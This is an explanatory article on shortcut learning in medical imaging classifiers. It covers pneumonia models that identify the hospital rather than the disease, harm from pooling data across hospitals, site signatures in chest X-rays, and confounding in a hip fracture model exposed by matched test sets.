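# Shortcut learning: how models come to depend on their training context, and whether explanations reveal it

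## What is a shortcut, and why is it a hidden dependence?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gives right answers for a reason that holds only in its training data. For example, an image classifier may label an animal a cow because of the grass around it. It will do well on cows standing on grass and fail on a cow at the beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups failures of this kind from image recognition, language processing and hiring software under one name. Another example in the paper is a pneumonia classifier that could recognise the hospital from a metal token on the X-ray. Medical models can also depend on the brand of scanner, a habit of the radiography staff or a tube in the patient's chest. A hospital that adopts a model will rarely share all of these with the hospitals that supplied the training images.

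### How developers train and test a classifier

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a score for a label, such as "pneumonia". Developers don't write this function by hand. They collect many labelled images, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, in small steps that reduce the average error on those images. The labels specify the correct answers but not how the model should reach them. Bell and Wang (2024) stress in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that infinitely many functions fit a given training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

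To check a model, developers compare its scores with the true labels on images not used in training. An internal test uses held-out images from the same sources as the training data. An external test uses images from a different source, such as another institution. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani and Klontzas, 2024) recommends these two terms and discourages the older word "validation" as ambiguous. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* found an external test in only 11 of 34 imaging studies. Images from another institution are not always enough. According to *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, a true external test requires a real difference in scanner makers, imaging protocols, patients or health systems.

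Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains the AUC as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* recounts how Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that it is equivalent to a standard rank statistic. If every patient's score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, so a model can keep its AUC at a new hospital while overestimating every patient's risk.

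### Between the useless rule and the intended one

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its place among all the decision rules a model could learn. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they changed the positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had relied on location and ignored shape.

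"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" sorts decision rules into four nested sets, using a toy example in which a model learns to tell stars from moons. The largest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "call it a star if there is a white pixel". The second contains the rules that classify the training pictures correctly. The third contains those that also work on new pictures of the same kind. In the toy example, this third set includes at least three rules: sort by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or sort by location. A model cannot tell from the training pictures alone which of the three the experimenters wanted. The fourth set contains the intended solution, here sorting by shape, which still works when position and size vary. Shortcuts are the rules that work on similar test data but fail when the data differ systematically.

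Shortcut learning differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has in effect memorised accidents of individual training images, so its accuracy falls on an internal test, which uses held-out images from the same hospitals. A shortcut relies on a regularity present in both the training and held-out images, so it raises the internal test score. More images from the same hospitals usually help against overfitting, but they also contain the regularity behind the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain numerous opportunities for shortcuts.

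A cue is any feature of the input that a model can use for its prediction. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue which predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection to the task. The training context is the set of sites, devices, patients, working routines and labelling practices that produced the data. A confounder is a factor linked to both the input and the label. For example, if a hospital reserves one scanner for its sickest patients, the scanner leaves traces in the image and is also linked to the diagnosis, so the traces predict disease.

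The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats a spurious correlation as a property of the data and calls it a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. This distinction affects what counts as evidence of a shortcut. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that being able to read the scanner or hospital off a model's internal representation does not show that its predictions depend on either. To show that, researchers must change the cue while keeping the clinical content the same, and see whether the prediction changes. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies the same logic to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In training, each task comes with its own irrelevant visual cue. The experimenters then swap the cues between tasks and count how often the robot attempts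 the task that belongs to the cue instead of the one in the instruction.

Whether a given cue has a "lasting connection to the task" is partly a judgement. Bell and Wang found very few machine-learning papers that used a formal causal definition of spuriousness. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails to generalise, because a human would not use it, or because it is socially harmful, and a correlation can be objectionable on one of these grounds but not another. The brightness of the night and the range of the tides both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious, but it is still a good predictor. For a model that will move between hospitals, it matters most whether the correlation generalises. A cue that meant the same thing in every hospital would do little harm when the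 model moved, even if it looked odd to a radiologist.

### The dependence in one formula

Suppose that a model has two things to go on: a sign of disease, such as a shadow on the lung, and a cue from the context, such as a marker on the film. Suppose also that the two are independent given the label. Among diseased patients, those with a shadow are no more likely to have the marker than those without, and the same goes for healthy people. The best possible prediction is then a sum. It is simplest to write in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

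log-odds(disease, given sign and cue) = log-odds(disease) + log [P(sign | diseased) / P(sign | healthy)] + log [P(cue | diseased) / P(cue | healthy)]

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of disease by the probability of the evidence among the diseased divided by its probability among the healthy. If the sign and the cue are independent within each group, that ratio splits into one factor for each, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves an equivalent form, which adds the log-odds from each feature alone and subtracts the prior log-odds once, because both include them.

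The first term is how common the disease is among the patients examined, which doctors know varies between hospitals. The second is how the disease appears in the body, and a shadow on the lung should mean much the same in Lyon as in Boston. The third depends on who places markers, on which patients and why, so there is no reason to expect it to hold outside the training context.

Suppose a marker appears on 90% of the diseased and 20% of the healthy training images. Its presence multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and its absence multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Both factors are correct in the training hospitals. At a hospital that marks every image, the marker carries no information, but a model trained on these images still multiplies the odds by 4.5. A patient whose real risk is 2% gets a score of about 8%, and the hospital gets false alarms. At a hospital that marks no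 images, the model multiplies everyone's odds by 0.125, so a patient whose real risk is 50% gets a score of about 11%, and the hospital misses disease.

The internal AUC can be misleading too. Suppose the shadow appears on 70% of diseased and 20% of healthy lungs. A model that used only the shadow would have an AUC of 0.75 at all of these hospitals. A model that uses both the shadow and the marker reaches about 0.92 on the internal test, so a sensible developer would choose it. At the hospital that marks every image, its AUC falls to 0.75. At a hospital whose staff mark half of all images at random, its AUC falls to about 0.63, below that of the shadow-only model, because it still ranks a marked image without a shadow above an unmarked image with one.

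The formula also distinguishes a failed shortcut from a change in the disease. If a new strain of a virus makes infected lungs look different, the second term becomes inaccurate, and the intended rule performs worse as a result. When a shortcut fails, the disease looks the same as before and only the third term is wrong.

Real cues often violate the independence assumption. Doctors insert chest drains to treat collapsed lungs, and do so more readily when the collapse is large, so the drain and the visible sign tend to appear together even among diseased patients. The sum still holds if the third term is replaced by the evidence the cue adds beyond the sign, and that quantity is just as local.

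On one widely used benchmark, a trained network behaves roughly like this sum. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) examined a network trained on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the bird. When the network was shown the bird alone, the background alone and the whole picture, its raw scores for the two parts added up to a good approximation of its score for the whole. Waterbirds is a single dataset with an unusually clean division between object and background, so the result supports the formula only as a description of what networks can do.

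A firmer reason to expect the third term in a trained model is that leaving it out makes the model less accurate in training. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, among classifiers that add up weighted features, any that drops an informative, non-redundant feature has a strictly higher expected loss than the best one that uses them all. A model's reliance on a cue is also not proportionate to the cue's real value. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that models tend to favour a cue that is easier to learn, or less noisy, than the relevant features.

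A simulation in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* measures how much a model can lose by relying on a shortcut. One feature agreed with the label 75% of the time in every environment. A second agreed with it 95% and 70% of the time in two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test environment. An ordinarily trained network scored 9.9% on the test environment, while a method designed to keep only the stable feature scored 74.9%. This reversal is more extreme than most changes between hospitals, but the mechanism is the same.

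### Why nobody writes the dependence down

Ordinary software that needs a particular database usually names it in a configuration file or a line of code. The model with the marker also needs the place of use to put markers on about 90% of its diseased patients' images and 20% of its healthy patients' images. A condition like this, which must hold at the place of use for the measured accuracy to carry over, is a context assumption. Nobody recorded this one because nobody chose it. The developers supplied images and labels, which do not specify how to solve the task. No line of code mentions a marker, and the third term is somewhere in the weights, mixed in with everything else.

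Testing may not reveal that a model depends on a shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observe that held-out data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so the model still scores well during both model selection and evaluation.

Developers would struggle to list every suspicious cue in advance because there are so many. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) names acquisition protocols, scanner artefacts, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows as sources. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds surgical ink on the skin, chest drains and laterality markers, the metal letters that technicians place in the X-ray field to show left or right, whose style differs between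 hospitals. It also points to cues that are not obvious to humans, which a list drawn up by eye would miss. Even for the listed cues, records may be missing. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) argues that hospitals and datasets differ so much in how they collect metadata and assign labels that tracking every potential cue is impractical.

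### The families of explanation method

If the dependence lies in the weights, researchers can try to find it by examining the trained model. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction that a separate method produces after training. Saliency maps colour the parts of an input by how much they influenced the prediction. Counterfactual images are edited to show what would change the prediction. Concept-based methods measure how strongly the output responds to a predefined concept, such as the presence of a chest drain. Global methods describe the model's behaviour as a whole, for example by clustering the saliency maps of many images into distinct strategies. Other methods analyse the network's internal activity. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) does this for chest X-rays with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the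 activity into separate features. An automated auditor then grades each feature from 0 (clear evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (clearly a by-product of how or where the image was taken, or of who the patient was).

Experimenters often test explanation methods with a planted shortcut, a cue they add to the training data so that they know what the model relies on. A matched test set can reveal reliance on suspected confounders without an explanation method. Researchers choose its cases so that those confounders are equally common among diseased and healthy people, which lowers the accuracy of a model that relied on them.

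## How did pneumonia classifiers come to read the hospital instead of the lungs?

The pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues mention, which could recognise a hospital from a metal token, comes from a study of three American hospital systems. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network that detects pneumonia in images from the hospitals it was trained on also does so in images from other hospitals. As far as they knew, nobody had yet checked this for any radiology network.

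The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH Clinical Center (the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. The share of images labeled with pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% at Indiana.

Zech and colleagues give two reasons for such a wide gap. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also meant different things. Curators labelled the Indiana images by reading the radiologists' reports, and the NIH used software with handwritten rules. For Mount Sinai, the researchers trained a text classifier on 405 reports they had labelled by hand. There, a report could count as positive even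 if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

The image classifier followed CheXNet, an earlier pneumonia model. It was a DenseNet-121, a standard image network with about seven million weights, which had already learned from everyday photographs before the researchers trained it further on X-rays shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. They trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the split between training and test data. The Indiana images served only as an external test. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

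| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues compared internal and external test results five times, and the internal AUC was significantly higher in three. The NIH model scored lower at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai model scored lower at the NIH, and the pooled model's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. The two single-hospital models also scored lower in Indiana, but those differences were not statistically significant.

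The pooled model had the highest AUC both in the internal tests and in Indiana, so a developer who relied on the internal tests would have picked the right model. But they would have been wrong to expect its AUC of 0.93 to hold in Indiana. The researchers also set a separate cut-off for each test set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. At these cut-offs, the pooled model correctly identified 71% of the images without pneumonia in the internal test and 23% in Indiana.

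### A rule that never looks at the lungs

The pooled model's AUC was 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images, about what the single-hospital models achieved on images from their own hospitals, but it was 0.931 on the two sets combined. AUC is based on pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, and when a test set combines two hospitals, many of those pairs have one patient from each.

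Zech and colleagues tried a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai case as more likely to be pneumonia than every NIH case. Its AUC was 0.861.

The reason is easy to work out. Let a be Mount Sinai's share of the diseased images and b its share of the healthy ones, and draw one diseased and one healthy image at random. The rule orders the pair correctly if the diseased image is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, which happens with probability a(1 − b). If both come from the same hospital, the rule gives a tie, which counts as half a success. So

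AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = (1 + a − b)/2

Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia images, so a is 0.915. It supplied 27,881 of the 138,648 other images, so b is 0.201. The formula gives 0.857, close to the 0.861 measured on the fifth of the images that the researchers had set aside for testing. These shares almost match those of the imaginary marker, which appeared on 90% of diseased and 20% of healthy images. Knowing that an image came from Mount Sinai multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 4.5, and knowing that it came from the NIH multiplies them by about 0.11.

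The same shares nearly account for the pooled model's AUC of 0.931. In about 73% of all pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. Another 18% of pairs are within Mount Sinai and 7% are within the NIH. A model that always ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, and ranked patients within each hospital as well as the pooled model did, would have an AUC of 0.73 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.07 × 0.733, or about 0.93.

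That doesn't prove that the network worked this way. The model trained only at Mount Sinai couldn't have learned that pneumonia rates differ between the two hospitals, yet it scored 0.862 on the combined test set, higher than at either hospital separately. Some of the separation between the hospitals may therefore come from Mount Sinai's patients looking sicker on X-rays.

It is also reasonable to raise the estimated risk for a patient from a hospital where pneumonia is common, but this doesn't help a doctor decide which of her patients are ill. All the patients of a doctor at Mount Sinai come from Mount Sinai, so the hospital contributes the same amount to each patient's score. It helps only in a test set that mixes hospitals. The predicted risks are also poorly calibrated at other hospitals. Zech and colleagues computed calibration slopes, which are 1 when predicted and observed risk rise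 at the same rate. The slope was 0.047 for the model trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH, and 10.4 for the model trained at the NIH and tested at Mount Sinai.

### Changing only how much pneumonia each hospital had

To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the inflated internal scores, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts. Each had 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a new network on each cohort and tested it on held-out images from the two hospitals and on images from Indiana. The column for the hospital-only rule is calculated from the formula above.

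| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Hospital-only rule (calculated) | Network, internal AUC | Network, Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia is equally common at the training hospitals, the internal and external AUCs agree. As the hospital becomes a better predictor of the diagnosis, the internal AUC rises and the Indiana AUC falls. In the most skewed cohort, the network performs very well on images from its own hospitals but not far above chance on those from Indiana. Every cohort had the same number of pneumonia cases, so the rise in internal AUC can't be explained by having more cases to learn from.

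The evidence for the drop in Indiana is weaker than the evidence for the rise in internal scores. The confidence intervals in Indiana are wide and overlap, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort and 0.552 to 0.730 for the most skewed one. The drop may also be partly due to a lack of variety in the training cases. In the skewed cohorts, 99% of the pneumonia cases came from a single hospital, and a network trained on one hospital's pneumonia may recognise another's less well even if it doesn't use cues about where an image comes from. Both this lack of variety and the use of hospital cues probably contributed to the drop. The lack of variety doesn't explain the internal scores, which rose whichever hospital had the extra cases.

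### How an X-ray gives away its hospital

The pneumonia classifier was not told which hospital each image came from, so it could use that information only if it could identify the hospital from the image itself. To test whether this was possible, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital. It was correct on 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%), and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

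They then drew activation maps, a kind of saliency map. The last convolutional layer of the network divides an image into a grid of 7 by 7 regions, and the map shows how strongly each region points to a given hospital. The corners of the image stood out, and so did the metal tokens that mark the left or right side of the body. But the network did not need the tokens to identify the hospital. Over a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such regions. Zech and colleagues suspect that the network was detecting subtle differences in how the hospitals take, process and compress their images.

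Such differences also exist within a single hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into those from inpatient wards and those from the emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model trained and used only at Mount Sinai could use the department as a shortcut. The researchers later found how the network told the departments apart by looking through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white, and with distinctive printed text.

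An internal test at Mount Sinai would not have exposed this. The researchers who found it had reason to look because a network had just separated the departments without error.

### What the study leaves open

The Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, so every external AUC measured there is imprecise. The single-hospital models showed no significant loss of performance in Indiana, but a moderate loss remains possible. The researchers did not set an analysis plan in advance. The three sets of labels also came from three different procedures, so some of the difference between hospitals is a difference in what counted as pneumonia.

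The largest gap in the evidence is which cue the pneumonia classifier used. The activation maps come from a different network, one trained to identify the hospital. The engineered cohorts give good evidence that a classifier's predictions depended on where the image came from, because the results changed when the researchers changed the link between hospital and disease. But they do not show whether the classifier used the tokens, the compression, the patients' posture or all of these. Zech and colleagues say they could not fully assess what else was behind the bias. The common summary that the model "looked at the metal token" goes beyond the evidence.

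### Why a second hospital's data can make a model worse

The natural remedy is to train on images from more hospitals. Compton, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *When More is Less* (2023), using four public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, the NIH collection and PadChest from Spain. They trained a DenseNet-121 on one hospital's images, trained it again with a second hospital's images added, and tested both versions on both hospitals. Twelve ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels gave 108 comparisons.

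The researchers measured worst-group accuracy. They split the test images into four groups (diseased and healthy, at each of the two hospitals) and recorded the accuracy in the group where the model did worst. This reveals when a model fails nearly all the diseased patients at one hospital, which an average can hide. In 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), adding training images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy. This happened under the most favourable conditions, since the test included images from that same hospital. When they held the number of training images constant, the figure rose to 51%.

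Compton and colleagues attribute the harm to the same mechanism as in the engineered cohorts. Pneumonia is labeled in 6.8% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 1.3% of the NIH images. Combining the two datasets creates a link between hospital and disease that neither has alone, since each comes from a single hospital. A model that relies on this link becomes more accurate on MIMIC patients with pneumonia and NIH patients without it, but less accurate on MIMIC patients without pneumonia and NIH patients with it.

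The researchers looked for this signature in the 47 cases of harm. In 37 of them, accuracy rose in the groups that the hospital shortcut gets right and fell in the groups it gets wrong. In 44, the worst group was one that the shortcut gets wrong. A correct use of anatomy should not lower accuracy in any group, so this is strong evidence that the models used the shortcut. But it comes only from a pattern of errors, since nobody altered the hospital's traces in an image to see whether the prediction changed with them.

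Adding data from another hospital almost always helped models detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but seldom helped them detect pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so a model gains less by relying on signs of which hospital an X-ray came from. For most diseases, results were worse when the disease was less common at the added hospital than at the original one.

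The median worst-group accuracy was low, at 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia, as expected when a disease is rare and the model calls almost everyone healthy. Accuracy depends on where the cut-off sits, and using a separate cut-off for each hospital would change these numbers without changing the model. Part of the measured harm may therefore come from a badly placed cut-off. This makes no difference to a patient whose pneumonia the model misses, but it affects the choice of repair.

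One repair is to discard healthy images from the hospital with less disease until the prevalences match. In the 47 cases where adding a second hospital had hurt performance, the balanced mixture beat the unbalanced one in 45, but it beat training on the single hospital in only 33 of those. In the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had helped, balancing made results worse in 26, probably because it throws data away.

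In theory, balancing can also fall short because it removes the overall link between hospital and disease but can leave them linked among images that look alike. Suppose a hazy patch usually means disease at one hospital and poor exposure at the other. If the rest of the image doesn't show which hospital it came from, the model's best prediction is a compromise between the two readings that depends on the mixture of hospitals in the training data. Compton and colleagues found some support for this in atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Balancing failed most often for that label, and the networks trained on it carried the least information about the hospital.

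*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports a starker case in breast imaging. A model trained on a single screening dataset had an AUC of 0.737 on that dataset. The experimenters then added abnormal cases from outside collections, an appealing way to make up for the rarity of cancer in screening. The AUC fell to 0.644 with one outside collection, 0.640 with another and 0.620 with both. Because every added image was abnormal, the model could label it correctly from its origin alone.

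### Site dependence in chest X-ray models of 2025 and 2026

Recent studies agree that chest X-rays still reveal their source, and disagree widely about how much accuracy a model loses when it moves.

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of the same four public collections and tested every network on all four. AUCs, averaged over six labels, ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 when networks were tested on images from the collection they were trained on. On other collections, many AUCs were near 0.5, which is what guessing would score. The networks trained on NIH images, for example, scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on Stanford's. Network design affected the scores less than the combination of training and test hospitals did.

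Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, also moved a classifier from the NIH to Stanford, and the average score of their DenseNet-121 over eight findings fell slightly, from 0.857 to 0.824. At two hospitals in Hanoi, its average over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893.

These results can't both be typical of NIH models at Stanford, but they came from different test sets. Chapagai and colleagues used 720 Stanford X-rays with labels agreed by several radiologists, and they attributed the improvement in Hanoi to cleaner labels. Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software had extracted from reports, kept only X-rays taken from back to front, and discarded part of the data to even out the classes. Noisy labels pull an AUC towards 0.5, but it would take a great deal of noise to bring it from 0.82 to near chance.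 Rafferty and Rajan's own NIH models scored between 0.72 and 0.90 on the Spanish images, so the near-chance results weren't general even within their study. Zech and colleagues' external AUCs lay between 0.70 and 0.82. The near-chance figures therefore seem a poor guide to the typical loss, though neither Chapagai and colleagues nor Rafferty and Rajan establish their cause.

Both studies found that cut-offs can fail at a new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues set each cut-off on NIH data and kept it for the other hospitals' images. The DenseNet's sensitivity for edema, fluid in the lungs, dropped from 0.424 to 0.008 at Stanford, where it found one of the 121 cases in the test set. It still ranked edema well, with an AUC above 0.82. Rafferty and Rajan mostly saw the opposite error. One of their networks, trained in Spain and tested on Stanford's images, flagged 99.7% of the diseased cases but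 cleared only 0.5% of the healthy ones, averaged over the six labels. A hospital could not have predicted either failure from the AUC alone.

Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested whether networks could tell which of the four collections an image came from, using 100,000 images from each. They cropped the images to the lungs and blacked out the top corners, where markers usually sit. The best network's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 99.3%, compared with 25% by chance. It scored 99.0% when only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels were visible, and 88.6% when the images showed only thin white outlines of the organs.

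Outlines contain no scanner noise or tokens, so part of the signal must come from something else. Dack and Dai suggest that organ shapes may contain hidden information about the patients. This is plausible because in Rafferty and Rajan's samples 63% of the Spanish patients were over 65, compared with 12% at the NIH. However, another network drew the outlines, and it may draw them differently for each collection.

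Some of what looks like a hospital's signature may also come from how its images were released to the public. Compton and colleagues found that an 8 by 8 pixel patch from the centre of an image was enough to separate MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from the NIH and PadChest collections with 99.6% accuracy, but to identify which of the four an image came from only 73% of the time. File format divides the collections the same way. Dack and Dai mention that they received the NIH and PadChest images as PNG files, a lossless format, and converted them to JPG to match the others. Because JPG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, the patch may have contained evidence of the file format and little about the hospital. A model that relied on file format would still score too high on a pooled test, and would lose that advantage at a new site.

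Recognition is harder with more sites to choose from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) covers large networks that developers pretrain on broad collections of medical images so that others can adapt them. A simple linear classifier, given these networks' internal representations of chest X-rays, identified the scanner's manufacturer among 15 with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common one. It identified the institution among 37 with 46.6% accuracy, compared with 20.3% for the most common. That is far below the near-perfect scores on two to four collections, but a model can still use a shortcut without identifying the hospital, because recognizing the scanner is enough if the sickest patients tend to be imaged on it.

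A model may be able to recognise where an X-ray came from without relying on that to make a diagnosis. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) pretrained a network on unlabelled NIH and Stanford images, and a linear classifier could then identify the source from the network's features with 98.9% accuracy. Repeating the pretraining with a penalty for carrying that information reduced the accuracy to 85.0%. They then trained a pneumonia detector on each version, using only NIH labels, and tested it on a third dataset. The mean AUC over three runs was 0.780 without the penalty and 0.724 with it, but the penalised runs varied so much that the difference means little. With only 240 pneumonia images for training, the experiment can't show that hiding the source is useless, but it does show that making the source harder to recognise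 doesn't guarantee better diagnosis at a new site.

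## What else do models absorb from the place where they were trained?

A pneumonia classifier that can recognise the hospital has indirect information about the hospital's scanners, routines, treatments, patients and reporting habits. Each of these cues becomes unreliable under different conditions.

| Origin of the cue | Example | Reuse that breaks the model |
|---|---|---|
| Device | scanner model, image contrast | other scanners or other image processing |
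| Workflow | urgent order, department | other rules about who gets an X-ray, when and on which machine |
| Treatment | chest drain | patients whom nobody has treated yet |
| Patient mix | age, build, a recent fall | a population in which these traits predict the disease differently |
| Labelling | findings that radiologists seldom report | a use that needs those findings |

Any of these changes can happen within the hospital where a model was trained, for example when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts using the model at an earlier stage of care.

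### Twenty targets in one hip X-ray

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, separated some of these origins within one health system, Mount Sinai. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients from 12 scanners. Software that read the radiologists' notes labelled 3% of the images as fractures. The researchers also had five facts about the patient (sex, age, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 about hospital processes, such as the scanner, department, order priority, technician and waiting times.

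The researchers used Inception-v3, a standard image network trained on everyday photographs, to turn each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, which they then compressed to ten. For fracture and each of the 19 other variables, they fitted a separate simple classifier to those ten numbers. For most variables with many values, they kept only the two most common values, so the scanner classifier had to tell two scanner models apart.

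All 20 classifiers, one for hip fracture and 19 for other variables, did better than chance at predicting from the X-ray. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its maker, 0.79 for how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray, and 0.78 for fracture. Fifteen of the 19 other variables were associated with fracture across the whole dataset, and the remaining four were associated with it on at least one scanner. A model that predicted fracture from the hospital-process variables alone, without the image, reached an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

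### How a matched test set works

Badgeley and colleagues tested whether the fracture classifier relied on these variables by changing the test set but not the classifier. The original test set had 5,970 X-rays, 207 of them with a fracture. They kept all 207 and paired each with one fracture-free X-ray as a control.

In the matched versions, each control had to resemble the fracture patient. The researchers measured resemblance with Gower's method, which can combine numbers and categories. Each variable contributes a difference between 0 and 1. For a number such as age, this is the gap between the two patients divided by the full range of ages. For a category such as scanner model, it is 0 if the two agree and 1 if they don't. The distance between two patients is the average of these differences. Each fracture is matched with the closest remaining control, which is then removed from the pool.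 For example, an 82-year-old woman who fell and had an urgent X-ray on a particular scanner is paired with another old woman who fell and had an urgent X-ray on that scanner, but whose hip is intact.

| How the researchers chose the controls | Fracture AUC |
|---|---|
| No selection (ordinary test set) | 0.78 |
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
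| Matched on patient and hospital-process variables | 0.52 |

Choosing controls at random raised the share of fractures from 3% to 50% but barely changed the AUC. Matching on age and sex, the usual precaution, also had almost no effect. After full matching, the classifier's AUC was indistinguishable from chance, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.58.

On a matched test set, the cue carries no information, but the classifier still applies its learned weight for the cue, which adds noise to its predictions. A classifier that combined a real sign of fracture with such cues should therefore lose some accuracy but stay above chance. The shadow-and-marker model followed this pattern, falling to 0.63 at the imaginary hospital that marked half its images at random. The hip classifier fell to 0.52, so it had learned too little about broken bones to detect with 207 fractures.

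It is harder to say which cues the model relied on. When Badgeley and colleagues matched patients on symptoms as well as age and sex, the odds of fracture on the two busiest scanners also evened out, though they had not yet matched on scanner. They think this happened because the hospital sends patients with different symptoms to different scanners. The drop to 0.67 may therefore be partly a scanner effect. Matching also balances only the variables that were recorded.

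Reliance on patient variables can do harm even where the model was trained. A doctor who knows that her patient is 85 and has just fallen already takes both facts into account. If the classifier's score also reflects them, she counts them twice. The researchers simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, which was better than the patient variables alone (0.79) but worse than a model trained on both together (0.86).

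### The hip model that passed

Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had trained on X-rays from Adelaide. The model's AUC was 0.99 with random controls and with fully matched ones.

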